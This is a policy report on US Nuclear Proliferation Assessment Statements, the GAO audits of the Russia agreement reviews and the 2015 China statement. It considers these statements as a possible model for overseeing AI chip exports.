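# Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statements and a possible counterpart for AI chip deals

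## What the assessment statement is and what the law requires

A Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement is an unclassified document in which the US State Department examines a proposed agreement for civilian nuclear trade with another country, mainly to assess whether the agreement contains enough safeguards to keep the trade from serving a weapons program. US law requires a statement for nearly every such agreement, and the main period of congressional review cannot begin until Congress receives the statement. A classified annex accompanies it.

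Reactor sales bring in money and tie the buyer to the seller for decades, but the fuel and the skill of handling it can also bring the buyer closer to a bomb. A government that wants the sale has reasons to play down that danger, so since 1978 Congress has required a written judgment of it before the trade starts. American exports of AI chips, the data-center processors that companies use to train and run AI models, raise a similar worry about where powerful technology ends up, and the nuclear statement is one possible model for addressing it in public.

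### The agreement and its nine criteria

The statement accompanies a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States needs such an agreement before it can export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025). The agreement sets the terms, and exporters then apply for a license for each shipment.

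Section 123, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, sets nine criteria for the text of a nuclear cooperation agreement. The partner must guarantee safeguards on everything it receives for as long as it keeps the items, and a partner without nuclear weapons must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Every partner must promise not to use the goods for explosives or any other military purpose, to protect nuclear material physically, and not to transfer material or facilities without US consent. The United States must have the right to take back its exports if a partner without nuclear weapons tests a device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. It must also be able to veto enrichment or reprocessing of the material, and the partner's choice of where to store plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The ninth criterion applies these terms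 to anything the partner builds with sensitive American nuclear technology.

These minimum terms leave a large gap on enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield bomb material. Enrichment concentrates uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The Act gives the United States a say over both where American material or technology is involved, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not require a partner to renounce them. The United Arab Emirates made a binding commitment to renounce them in its 2009 agreement. Vietnam stated only an intention to buy fuel on the international market, in the preamble to its 2014 agreement. Both agreements can satisfy all nine criteria, so a finding that an agreement meets them reveals little about its risk.

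The President may exempt an agreement from any criterion after finding that including that criterion would seriously harm US nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. According to the Congressional Research Service, no agreement now in force is formally exempt, although a special 2006 statute waived some of the requirements for cooperation with India.

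### Two tasks for the author

The statute sets two requirements for the statement. First, the State Department must analyze whether the text of the agreement is consistent with the whole Atomic Energy Act, with specific attention to each of the nine criteria. This is a legal check, in which a lawyer compares the draft with the statute to confirm that it contains each guarantee.

The second task requires judgment about the world. The Department must address whether the agreement's safeguards, its other control mechanisms and the partner's peaceful-use assurances are adequate to "ensure" that American assistance will not further any military or nuclear explosive purpose. Read literally, this is a demanding test, because no inspection system can guarantee that outcome. But the U.S. Code does not prescribe a method for applying the test. It does not set a scale of risk, list scenarios to consider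 or require the author to state a level of confidence. It also does not expressly require a view on whether the partner wants a bomb or how its neighbors would react. An author can discuss those questions as part of adequacy or can simply describe the inspection arrangements. Most of the variation in quality between statements therefore has to come from this second task.

The statement is separate from the President's own finding. Before an agreement can take effect, the President must determine in writing that carrying it out will promote the common defense and security and will not constitute an "unreasonable risk" to it. That test lets the President weigh benefits against risks and accept a risk that seems reasonable given the benefits. The statement does not involve that weighing. In principle, its author could report a weakness in the controls and the President could still approve the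 agreement because a rival supplier would otherwise win the business and demand less.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent body that regulates civilian nuclear power and licenses reactor exports, provides a third opinion. It gives the President its views and recommendations on the agreement in a separate letter, according to *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO described the NRC's role in producing the assessment statement as mainly consultative. The NRC has more power later, when a company applies to export something and the NRC must decide for itself whether the export would harm national security. Once an agreement reaches the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate, either committee can also ask the NRC and the Departments of State, Energy and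 Defense for their views on whether the agreement's controls are adequate.

A 1978 provision, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack's *Review of Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statements*, bars courts and regulatory bodies from compelling the Department to produce a statement or reviewing whether it did so adequately. Congress extended the bar to the annexes in 1998. The only sanction for leaving the statement out is that the clock for the main congressional review does not start. A thin or evasive statement carries no sanction beyond the reaction of the members who read it.

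### From an independent agency to the State Department

*Public Law 95-242* (1978), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, created the duty to write the statement and assigned it to the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The State Department negotiated the agreements, with the technical help and concurrence of the Department of Energy. The law required the negotiators to consult the Director, so he was not wholly detached from the deal, but he had not negotiated it himself. The statement went to the President under his name. At that time it had only the second task, judging adequacy.

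Congress added the criterion-by-criterion analysis in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. The act also introduced 30 days of consultation with the two foreign affairs committees and made agreements harder for Congress to block. Until then, the two houses could block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. After the Supreme Court cast doubt on such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the act substituted a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

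Congress changed the statement's author in 1998, when it voted to abolish ACDA. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Cooperation with other nations* shows that the drafters replaced the Director of ACDA with the Secretary of State and removed ACDA from the agencies whose views the committees could request. They also added a sentence requiring a classified annex that summarizes relevant secret information, prepared in consultation with the Director of Central Intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence now has that consulting role.

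The statement lost an author from outside the State Department. President Kennedy had deliberately kept the agency separate, according to *'Not with a bang but a whimper'*, an Arms Control Association editorial on ACDA's last day. He thought the foreign service cared more about good relations with individual countries than about arms control. The agency reported to both the President and the Secretary of State, and it sometimes used that independence. According to later testimony to the U.S. Senate, it pressed for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while the State Department was promoting a shared nuclear force with NATO allies.

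John Holum, the agency's last director, described a second case, closer to the work of an assessment statement, at a briefing transcribed in the USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999). Under US law, Pakistan could receive some aid only if the President certified the state of its nuclear program. ACDA argued that the President could no longer certify that Pakistan was not pursuing a weapons capability, but the officials in charge of relations with Pakistan resisted. The first President Bush eventually sided with ACDA.

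Holum said that dissent at ACDA had been a reflex, but that after the merger it would require an important issue, because disagreeing with the Secretary is "a bigger step" for an under secretary. He still expected it to happen. The merger plan made the new under secretary for arms control a senior adviser to both the President and the Secretary, communicating with the President through the Secretary. Holum had been nominated for that post and so had an interest in presenting the merger well, which gives his admission about dissent more weight than his reassurances.

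But ACDA was weaker in the 1990s than it had been in the 1960s. The Arms Control Association, which deplored the agency's closure, conceded that its influence had always depended on the President's interest, that its directors under Reagan opposed arms control as often as they favored it, and that the Clinton administration had left senior posts empty. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* found that ACDA's expertise had spread across the government, but that nuclear nonproliferation was among the few fields where the agency was still ahead. So the reform took the statement away from an agency that was weak overall but stronger in this field. Nobody has shown by comparing statements from before and after 1999 that the later ones are softer. The concern is structural, because the department that negotiates an agreement now also certifies that its controls are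 adequate, so a critical statement would criticize the department's own work.

Other changes strengthened the process. The annex gave intelligence officials a statutory role, though only in the classified part. Congress also tightened the rule for "subsequent arrangements", which are follow-on deals under an existing agreement, such as consent to reprocess fuel. Previously, ACDA's Director could choose whether to write a statement when he thought an arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation. Under the wording Congress drafted in 1998, the Secretary of State must write one in that case, and must also do so if the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense or the NRC takes that view.

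Responsibility for this work has also shifted within the State Department. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, counted four reorganizations of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus since the late 1990s. He also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio planned to merge two of the bureaus, and that current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity in the field.

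### From draft to Congress

The process starts with negotiation, and since 2008 the President has had to keep the two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed" during the talks. Moore (2014), a former senior aide to the Senate committee, wrote in *Statement Submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that in his experience the committee was rarely informed to that standard.

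While the agreement is being negotiated, the State Department drafts the statement and the annex. It sends the annex to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, and shows both documents to the NRC, whose commissioners vote on whether to recommend the agreement. In 2009 GAO found that no written procedures governed these consultations. After the consultations, the Secretaries of State and Energy jointly submit the agreement to the President with the statement, the annex and the agencies' views. If the President is satisfied, he makes the "unreasonable risk" determination and authorizes signature.

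Congress has two periods of review. For the first, of at least 30 days, the President gives the two committees the text and the unclassified statement and consults them on whether the terms meet the Act. For the second, of 60 days, the agreement goes to Congress as a whole, and this period cannot start until the statement and its annexes have arrived. The committees must hold hearings and report. If one has not reported a resolution after 45 days, the resolution moves on without it. (Agreements that involve no significant nuclear material and no reactor above five thermal megawatts need only a 30-day committee review.)

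The Congressional Research Service explains that, in practice, the President sends everything at once and the two periods run back to back. The package includes the President's approval, so the members consulted in the first 30 days are reviewing a text he has already endorsed.

The 90 days are days of "continuous session", which include weekends but not long recesses. If a Congress adjourns for good before the count is complete, the count restarts from zero. An administration that wants an agreement in force therefore has a strong reason to finish the paperwork early enough in an election year for the 90 days to run before Congress adjourns. When time looked short for an agreement with Norway in 2016, Congress passed a separate law to approve it.

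Unless the President has exempted the agreement from a criterion, it may enter into force at the end of the 60 days if Congress does nothing. To stop it, both houses must pass a joint resolution of disapproval and, if the President vetoes it, override him with two-thirds majorities. Moore told the committee that it could approve Taiwan's renewed agreement just by waiting, and that in the past it had generally held no hearing. He also pointed out that Congress rarely receives a statement. Taiwan and South Korea had agreements dating from 1972, and Congress had never received a statement on either country's program until Taiwan's arrived in January 2014. Taiwan's new agreement has no end date, so Congress may never see another one on Taiwan. Most agreements last 30 years, and Section 123 does not require the Department to update a statement during that time.

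Section 123 does not require anyone to publish the statement either. It must be unclassified, and it must go to the President and then to Congress. The public sees it because Congress customarily prints the President's unclassified submissions as House Documents; the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, for instance, is in House Document 111-43. The same Act does require publication for subsequent arrangements. Before one can take effect, the Secretary of Energy must publish a finding in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, that it will not harm national security. Congress can also control which agreements go forward by restricting submission of the assessment statement, as it did in 2019 for certain countries that have not accepted wider IAEA inspections.

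### AI chips and export licenses

AI chips do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The most capable models need many thousands of these chips linked together in data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of chips above a performance level set in its rules. A company applies to BIS for permission to supply a particular buyer, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments can review the application. Section 123 does not cover these chips.

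Exported chips can end up serving someone the US government did not approve through either diversion or remote access. Diversion means moving the chips to a user or use outside the approval, as when a distributor in a permitted country quietly ships servers to a company that could not have obtained a license. With remote access, the chips stay where they are, and a customer in another country rents time on them over a network and takes the results, which may include a finished AI model. An inspector can discover that chips are missing by counting those in a data center, much as an IAEA inspector accounts for fuel rods. Counting chips does not detect remote access, for which the inspector needs records of who used the chips and for what, held by the company that runs the data center.

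## The Russia statements of 2008 and 2010 and what GAO found

Because the statute prescribes no method, the quality of an assessment statement depends on who writes it, who checks the draft and how long they have. GAO has examined this work twice, both times for the same agreement with Russia. President Bush submitted the agreement in May 2008 and withdrew it four months later because of Russia's war in Georgia. President Obama resubmitted it in May 2010 with a revised statement. GAO found faults in how both statements were prepared, including some in 2010 that the State Department had agreed to fix the year before.

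### The statement that went to Congress in 2008

Russia already had nuclear weapons, so American reactor sales could not create a new nuclear-armed state. Congress worried more about Russia's dealings with Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2011), the Clinton administration and, at first, the Bush administration refused to conclude an agreement while Russia was building Iran a power reactor at Bushehr. The policy changed in 2006, after Russia had arranged to take back the reactor's spent fuel, from which Iran could otherwise have extracted plutonium, and had taken a tougher line on Iran's nuclear program.

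The unclassified 2008 statement accompanied the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2008-19* (2008). Most of its 26 pages describe Russia's nuclear industry, its export policies and its joint work with the United States on securing warheads and material. A few pages then go through the nine criteria. Two did not apply because they bind only partners without nuclear weapons. The ninth, on sensitive nuclear technology, did not come into play either, because the two governments would have had to amend the agreement before transferring any such technology.

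The State Department wrote openly about its disagreements with Russia. It said Russia's nuclear cooperation with a few countries had been "problematic". Russia had agreed to build a research reactor in Burma, where the Department called the risk of proliferation, accident or diversion "unacceptably high". The Department also recorded that the United States and nearly all other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, rejected Russia's justification for selling fuel to India. In about three pages on Iran, it described its fear that Iran could use the Bushehr project as cover for buying other equipment, and the measures it had urged Russia to take to reduce that risk. It reported assurances from "the highest levels" in Russia that the government would not tolerate cooperation with Iran that violated Security Council resolutions. It referred readers to the classified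 annex for further details of the proliferation concerns.

The Department did not explain how these facts supported its conclusion that the controls were adequate. That finding takes up one sentence, which closely follows the wording of the statute. Yet earlier in the same document, the Department had noted that Russia had offered only some of its civilian facilities for IAEA safeguards and that the IAEA had not selected any of them. The agreement provided for back-up safeguards if the IAEA's were not in operation, but the Department did not describe how they would work. There was a reasonable argument for the conclusion, which the Department left readers to work out: Russia was then diluting 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons into reactor fuel, so it hardly needed American fuel to make bombs.

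The Department ended the statement by recommending that the President approve the agreement and find that it posed no unreasonable risk. One short list contained both its judgment of the controls and its advice on the deal.

### The 2008 review

GAO reconstructed the review by interviewing officials at the State and Energy Departments, the NRC and ODNI, and by reading the statement and two versions of the classified annex. The audit ran from June 2008 to June 2009.

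The State Department was still drafting the annex when it gave the NRC the unclassified statement on January 16, 2008. On January 31 the Department's nonproliferation bureau released a first draft of the annex to the intelligence agencies. The draft went through the Department's intelligence bureau and ODNI's Office of Legislative Affairs before reaching analysts at the National Intelligence Council, a part of ODNI, on February 5. The State Department wanted comments by February 15, so ODNI had fewer than ten working days to send the draft to five agencies, collect their comments and combine them.

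ODNI officials told GAO that the draft was poorly sourced, so the agencies needed longer to verify some of its points. Their comments were mostly technical. The officials said there had been no time for more substantive analysis, such as working out whether the annex should have covered other issues.

A rushed review can lose depth even when every agency replies. A reviewer with only a few days checks the sentences already in the draft. Finding and adding missing information takes longer, because the reviewer has to go back to the agency's own files, decide what a member of Congress would need to know and argue for including it. If the sources are also unclear, checking the existing sentences takes most of the available time. Every sentence in the finished annex can then be accurate while something important is missing.

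The State Department conceded that the deadline was short, but pointed out that the comments did not arrive until March 4 and that nobody had asked for an extension. The analysts had received the draft four weeks earlier, which weakens the complaint about time. The complaint still has some force, because agencies that expect to have ten days plan ten days' work, and late comments are not necessarily more thorough. GAO did not report what the agencies were doing between February 15 and March 4.

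State Department officials said they first heard of the sourcing problem from GAO. ODNI replied that it had raised the problem when it sent its comments on March 4, and it asked GAO to remove or correct the State Department's version. GAO printed both accounts.

Poor communication was part of the problem. The nonproliferation bureau wrote the annex and ODNI officials checked it, but the ODNI officials dealt with the bureau only through their legislative affairs office. They did not know how the bureau had used their comments, and they received the final annex only after Congress had it.

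The NRC had a different problem. Its commissioners voted on the wrong version of the annex. The State Department sent the NRC a draft on March 19 and received staff comments two days later. On April 8 the Department sent an updated version and asked for any further comments by April 17. It had not marked this version as a draft, and the commissioners and their staff took it to be final. The commissioners voted unanimously on April 29 to recommend the agreement, and the State Department told them about the mistake only after the vote.

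GAO compared the two versions and found that the differences were "not merely editorial in nature". The drafters had updated some points, added significant amounts of new text and substance elsewhere, and deleted some information. Because the annex is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much these changes mattered.

State Department officials accepted blame for failing to mark the draft, but thought the NRC should have made sure it had the latest text. The NRC did not ask for an updated copy until July 29, eleven weeks after the agreement had gone to Congress, and received the final version two days later. The State Department officials also maintained that none of the changes would have altered the outcome of the vote. The commissioners' response supports this claim, since they decided not to vote again or revise their recommendation after seeing the final annex. One commissioner told GAO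 that he would not have changed his vote, but that the process still worried him.

However, an unchanged vote is a weak test. In their April 30 letter to the President, the commissioners wrote that, in their view, the agreement included the provisions the law required and offered a sufficient framework for cooperation. That judgment rests largely on the text of the agreement, so it could stay the same even if an annex about Russia's conduct changed substantially. Export licensing decisions depend much more on conduct. NRC officials told GAO that they had learned of certain sensitive proliferation issues only by reading the annex, and thought that the intelligence agencies should have told them sooner. They doubted that they would get timely information when licensing exports to Russia.

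The administration hurried because of the congressional calendar. State Department officials told GAO that it wanted the agreement in Congress early enough in May for 90 days of continuous session to pass before the 2008 elections ended the session. The Secretaries of State and Energy sent their joint memorandum to the President on May 1, he made his determination on May 5, the two countries signed in Moscow on May 6, and Congress received the agreement on May 13. But GAO cited a Congressional Research Service count that put the expected adjournment date, September 26, at only the 77th day. If that count is right (GAO did not check it), the administration rushed the review to meet a deadline it would miss anyway, unless Congress extended its session or returned after the election.

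### What GAO did not judge in public

On May 7, 2008, two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, urged the President to answer questions about Russian support for Iran's nuclear and missile programs before he submitted the nuclear agreement with Russia (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Dingell, Stupak to President*, 2008). He submitted it six days later. The committee's *Dingell, Stupak Request GAO Probe State Department’s Assessment of Russian Nuclear Pact* (2008) says the two then asked GAO to examine how the State Department had produced the statement, whether it had reviewed all the relevant material, and whether the statement's conclusions were fully supported. The Congressional Research Service explains that some members feared the Department had left out information about nuclear trade between Russia and Iran.

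GAO's published report deals with the first of these. Horner reported in *Process for Nuclear Pacts Flawed, GAO Says* that GAO had answered the more substantive questions in classified oral briefings to congressional staff, according to sources involved with the report. GAO may therefore have formed a view on whether the State Department was right about Russia, but any such view is not public. The 2010 audit has the same limit, covering only the time agencies had, the procedures they followed and the completeness of their reviews. Neither public report shows whether the conclusions about Russia were right.

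There is little public evidence from other sources. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports from 2008 that Russian organizations had transferred sensitive nuclear technology to Iran, and that the Russian government had stepped in at a high level to stop it. The unclassified statement of 2008 includes the assurances from Russia's leaders but doesn't mention this episode. The members may have had this kind of omission in mind, or the drafters may have covered the episode in the annex, where the Congressional Research Service thought there might be further details. If the reports are right, Russian exporters had got around the controls, but Moscow had acted when someone complained.

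GAO made three recommendations to the State Department in June 2009. The department should clarify what each agency does in the review. It should write procedures that include a chance for the intelligence agencies to see the final annex before the agreement goes to Congress. It should also give the NRC the final documents and enough time before any vote.

The Department did not object to any of this, though it denied that the faults had kept it from doing its job. It promised only to discuss roles with the other agencies and then "consider" more formal procedures. It also said that the administration, not the Department, decides when an agreement goes to Congress, which was fair, since the hurry had come from the administration. ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed.

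The lawmakers who had asked for the audit wanted a firmer response. In the Office of Edward J. Markey's *GAO Report Finds Flaws in President Bush’s Nuclear Agreement with Russia*, Stupak called the problems systemic and said Congress should not consider any more agreements until the government had fixed them. Markey wanted similar assurances before any vote on the pending agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

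### The second review, in April 2010

By spring 2010 the Obama administration had decided that the situation in Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating enough on Iran. The State Department began circulating the documents in early April, ten months after GAO's report, but still had not written the procedures. In June its officials told GAO that other issues had been more pressing.

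For its *2010 Resubmission of the U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2010), GAO compared the statements and annexes of both years, read the agencies' messages to one another and interviewed officials again. This time it included the Defense Department, whose role in the process nobody had told GAO about during the first audit. The State Department consults the Defense Department at this stage in practice, though the law does not generally require it to. In 2008 the statement had a single annex, classified top secret, with material on intelligence sources and methods. In 2010 the State Department added a second annex, classified secret.

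The NRC's review went much better in 2010 than in 2008. The NRC got the two weeks or more it had asked for to review any agreement. In consultation with the State Department, it had also written procedures that require its staff to confirm that the commissioners have the same documents the President will receive. The State Department now marked its drafts. Officials at both agencies gave the procedures part of the credit for the improvement. Fixing the 2008 failure took little effort, and the NRC did much of the work. The commissioners voted on April 22 and again recommended approval, as the NRC (2010) told the President in a letter that day.

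Energy Department officials also had no complaint about how much time they had. They had started working with the State Department about three weeks before it formally asked for the Energy Secretary's concurrence.

The intelligence agencies had one week in 2010, no longer than in 2008, yet ODNI officials called it reasonable. They said that the agencies had done most of the analysis two years earlier and that the top-secret annex had hardly changed, which GAO confirmed. Reusing analysis makes sense when the facts haven't changed, but the agencies were relying on the 2008 review, which ODNI officials had said was too short for substantive analysis. Their comments in 2010 focused on whether the new information was accurate. Quite possibly, nobody went back to the question left over from 2008 of whether the annex should have covered something else.

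The rushed schedule affected the Defense Department most. It received the documents on April 9, with comments due on April 20. On the morning of April 16, the State Department e-mailed to ask for comments by two o'clock that afternoon, cutting the review from twelve days to eight. It said it would assume approval if it heard nothing within 24 hours. The US European Command, the military headquarters whose area includes Russia, could not comment in time. Defense officials also said that the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, phoned to urge them to finish. They came to believe that the administration had already decided the outcome.

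State Department officials responded that the Defense Department had concurred with the findings and cleared the documents, and GAO added this to its report. Defense did concur, but that is little evidence that anyone had read the documents carefully. Defense officials called their own review incomplete, and under the e-mail's terms, a failure to reply would also have counted as approval.

The drafts were also unfinished. Defense officials found blank spaces, placeholder text and unexplained highlighting in the statement and its annexes, and said the State Department had not told them how it would fill the gaps. The State Department replied that its covering e-mail had explained that the highlighting in the top-secret annex marked changes from the 2008 text. GAO records no explanation for the blanks. A department that clears a draft with blanks is approving text it has not seen, much as the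 NRC did in 2008.

Officials disputed GAO's finding about the secret annex most directly. ODNI had sent all three documents to six intelligence organizations and asked each to review the whole set. The Energy Department's intelligence office told GAO in July 2010 that it had not reviewed the secret annex. The office usually looked only at top-secret documents, and it believed that the two annexes contained similar information, but State Department officials said that the annexes dealt with distinct topics, and GAO confirmed this by reading them.

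In September ODNI gave a different account. Citing statements from the Energy office, it said the analysts had concentrated on the top-secret annex but had also checked the other two documents for accuracy and completeness. GAO kept its finding because officials from that office had told it several times in one meeting that the top-secret annex was their only responsibility, and other Energy Department officials had read GAO's draft report and agreed with its facts. GAO's version seems more likely, since it came directly from the office concerned, before the office had any published criticism to answer. The finding covers only one of six organizations, and GAO did not report that the other five had skipped anything.

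Once again, the intelligence agencies did not see the final statement and annexes before Congress did. ODNI had complained about this in the case of the 2008 statement, but its officials now told GAO that they did not need to see the final versions. GAO disagreed, arguing that a final review would take little effort and would help ensure that the documents included all the relevant intelligence.

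GAO published these findings on September 21, 2010, during the congressional review period. Members had introduced resolutions for and against the agreement in May and June. Congress did not adopt a resolution of disapproval, the review period ended on December 8, and the agreement entered into force on January 11, 2011.

### The procedures of August 2010

The State Department wrote its procedures while GAO's second audit was under way. It had none when the auditors first met its officials on June 24, had a draft by July 26, and handed over the final version on August 18, more than three months after the agreement had gone to Congress. The Energy and Defense Departments and the NRC had approved the text, but GAO found that the State Department had not given ODNI a chance to review it.

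The procedures set out how officials develop, review and send on an agreement and its documents. They name the offices that receive each document and set an expected review time of three to four weeks, which would have been a clear improvement on both Russia reviews. But they make an exception when the National Security Council sets a specific deadline, and Defense officials had named the Council as a source of the pressure on them in April. The exception may have been unavoidable, since the State Department could hardly write a rule that bound the White House. Still, it leaves reviewers with the least protection when the White House is in a hurry, as it was both times with Russia.

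Under the procedures, the State Department will consult ODNI to ensure that the statement and annex are accurate and complete. The procedures do not specify how or how often, and they omit GAO's recommendation that the intelligence agencies see the final annex. They name the Energy Department's intelligence office as a reviewer without specifying what it should review, even though the office had a misunderstanding about the secret annex only a few months earlier. For the Defense Department, they list the Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs' planning staff but not the European Command, so whether it sees a future agreement depends on those two offices passing it on.

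The final procedures also include no way to resolve disagreements among agencies. Defense officials told GAO that the draft was written on the assumption that every agency would accept the statement's findings, and that they had asked the State Department to add a way of resolving differences. State Department officials said they had never heard of this concern. GAO replied that Defense officials had given it this information directly in an interview on August 11.

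If Defense Department analysts think Russia's record on Iran is worse than the draft suggests, they can send a comment, but the State Department, which negotiated the agreement, decides whether to use it. Congress then receives a single text with no sign that anyone objected. A procedure for disagreements could require the State Department to send any unresolved objection to the President with the statement, without giving other agencies a veto. This would come close to what GAO recommended.

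The State Department also rejected GAO's broader argument. Its officials said the lack of written procedures had not caused the problems of 2010, and that they had no authority over how other agencies ran their own reviews. GAO thought procedures would have prevented some of the trouble. The evidence is mixed. The NRC's experience supports GAO, because written steps helped solve the problem of the wrong draft. A written list of tasks would probably also have got the secret annex read. But the Defense Department's lost days resulted more from White House pressure, and the procedures the State Department eventually wrote would have allowed the same thing again.

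### What became of the recommendations

GAO made three more recommendations in 2010, and it later recorded what had happened to all six.

| GAO's recommendation | Status | GAO's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: clarify each agency's role | Implemented | The August 2010 procedures and, for ODNI, a 2012 law |
| 2009: write procedures, with a chance for intelligence agencies to review the final annex | Implemented | The same procedures and law |
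| 2009: give the NRC enough time and final documents before it votes | Implemented | The NRC had both in 2010 |
| 2010: give every reviewing agency enough time | Implemented | Experience with two later agreements and, for ODNI, the 2012 law |
| 2010: provide for conflicting views before the documents go to the President | Not implemented | The State Department thought its existing process sufficient |
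| 2010: clarify the intelligence agencies' role and have them review the final documents unless they see no need | Implemented | The 2012 law |

GAO counted five of its six requests as met, but it accepted some loose substitutes. The law in the table is the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2012, which the President signed in January 2012. Section 305 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write an addendum to every assessment statement. GAO describes the addendum as a comprehensive analysis of the other country's export controls on nuclear-related items. According to GAO, the Senate report on the act presented the addendum as a response to the problems GAO had found. The Director provides it to the President and to the intelligence and foreign relations committees, according to the summary in LegiScan's *US HB1892*.

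In one respect this is more than GAO had wanted. In 2008 ODNI officials could only send comments to the State Department and hope that the drafters used them. Under Section 305 the Director writes a separate document, and the State Department does not control its conclusions. But the document is only required to cover export controls. These matter a great deal for a country like Russia, where Congress worried about what might leak to Iran, but are less central when the worry is that the partner itself might want a bomb. The addendum also does not give the agencies a look at the final statement and annex, which GAO had recommended in both reports. GAO decided that the law met the "intent" of its recommendation and closed it. ODNI had by then said that it did not want the final look, so there was perhaps little point in pressing.

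The evidence that reviewers now had enough time came from the next two agreements the State Department submitted, with Vietnam and with the IAEA. NRC officials said they had had adequate time for both. Energy officials argued that they are guaranteed the time they need because their Secretary has to sign every agreement before it goes to the President. Defense officials reported no problems but had no data on whether the time had been adequate. GAO treated the absence of complaints as sufficient. That is weak evidence for Defense, the one department that had run out of time in 2010, especially because neither Vietnam nor the IAEA had a record with Iran like Russia's for Defense's regional commands to examine.

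The State Department did not act on the recommendation about conflicting views. The August 2010 procedures were still in effect in August 2014, and department officials told GAO that those procedures were sufficient to deal with any disagreement. The NRC could still send the President its views in its own letter, and the Director of National Intelligence now had the addendum. The procedures gave the Defense Department no comparable route, so Congress might learn of its objections only if one of the foreign affairs committees asked.

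## The China statement of 2015 and the risk of military use

China, like Russia, already had nuclear weapons, and the State Department mainly had to judge whether China's armed forces might use civilian American technology and whether Chinese firms might sell sensitive goods to states that wanted weapons or missiles. The first concern also arises in the debate over AI chip sales to China. The existing agreement, signed in 1985, was due to expire in December 2015. The President approved a 30-year replacement on April 10 (White House, 2015), and Congress received it on April 21.

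President Obama's covering message, printed in the Congressional Record's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (2015), lists four assessment documents. The unclassified statement accompanied the message, while two classified annexes and the intelligence director's addendum on export controls went to Congress separately. Congress had introduced the addendum after GAO's audits of the Russia statements. It had to cover actual or suspected transfers to countries of concern, which was a central question for China.

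### Exports by Chinese firms

In passages quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the Department acknowledged that "proliferation involving Chinese entities remains a significant concern" despite better regulations. The United States had imposed sanctions on numerous Chinese companies and individuals since 1997, including state-owned enterprises. The state-owned firms had improved, and by 2015 most of the sanctioned firms were small or medium-sized private companies. Most of these dealt in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Department also said China's construction of new reactors in Pakistan was inconsistent with the commitments China made when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

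Outsiders could check much of the 2015 statement against public sources. The Congressional Research Service compared it with public intelligence and Defense Department reports. China had helped Pakistan's weapons program, and in 1991 it had supplied Iran with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In 1997 China agreed to cancel the transfer of a uranium conversion plant to Iran, and the Service found no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran in the public intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011. But in February 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to remain a source of dual-use goods for Iran, North Korea and Syria. This evidence fits the statement's account that the Chinese government had mostly stopped such transfers but private firms had not.

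Officials were at least as frank in person. Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary whose bureau negotiates 123 agreements, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on May 12 that China lacked the enforcement capability, some of the laws and the political commitment to control dual-use exports properly (hearing transcript, *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China*, 2015). When Senator Edward Markey asked whether he could confirm that Chinese entities no longer sold such technology to North Korea or other countries, Countryman answered "No."

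Markey and Countryman disagreed about the reason for the failure. Markey pointed to Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, a Chinese businessman under US indictment whom Countryman called a primary agent for Iran's ballistic missile program. Markey argued that a government that had jailed 44 journalists the year before could stop one arms dealer if it wanted to. Countryman attributed the failure partly to a lack of capacity and partly to a lack of will, and noted that Lee had money and lawyers. The reason matters when judging whether controls are adequate, because American training can help a government that lacks trained inspectors but does little about one that prefers not to act.

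### From the danger to the conclusion

The Department also addressed China's military aims directly in the statement. It wrote that China's strategy involved "the acquisition of foreign technology as well as greater civil-military integration", both of which could make modernizing its forces cheaper and faster. The Department concluded that this "requires close scrutiny of all end users of U.S. technology".

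In the passages that lawmakers and the Congressional Research Service quoted, only that sentence explains why the agreement was judged safe despite the danger, and it relies on work that officials would do later. Countryman made the same argument when the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, asked whether China would use the agreement to speed up its military development. Countryman had no doubt that China would try to benefit in every field, including the military, but he said the agreement was only the start of frustrating that effort, which officials would do through licensing.

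Relying on licensing makes some sense, since the agreement did not commit the United States to any particular export. But almost any agreement would pass the law's test of adequate controls if it were enough to say that licensing officers will catch the problems. An assessment that relies on licensing should show how well licensing works, for instance by reporting how many applications the government had refused or how many diversions it had found. Neither government witness gave the senators such a record in public.

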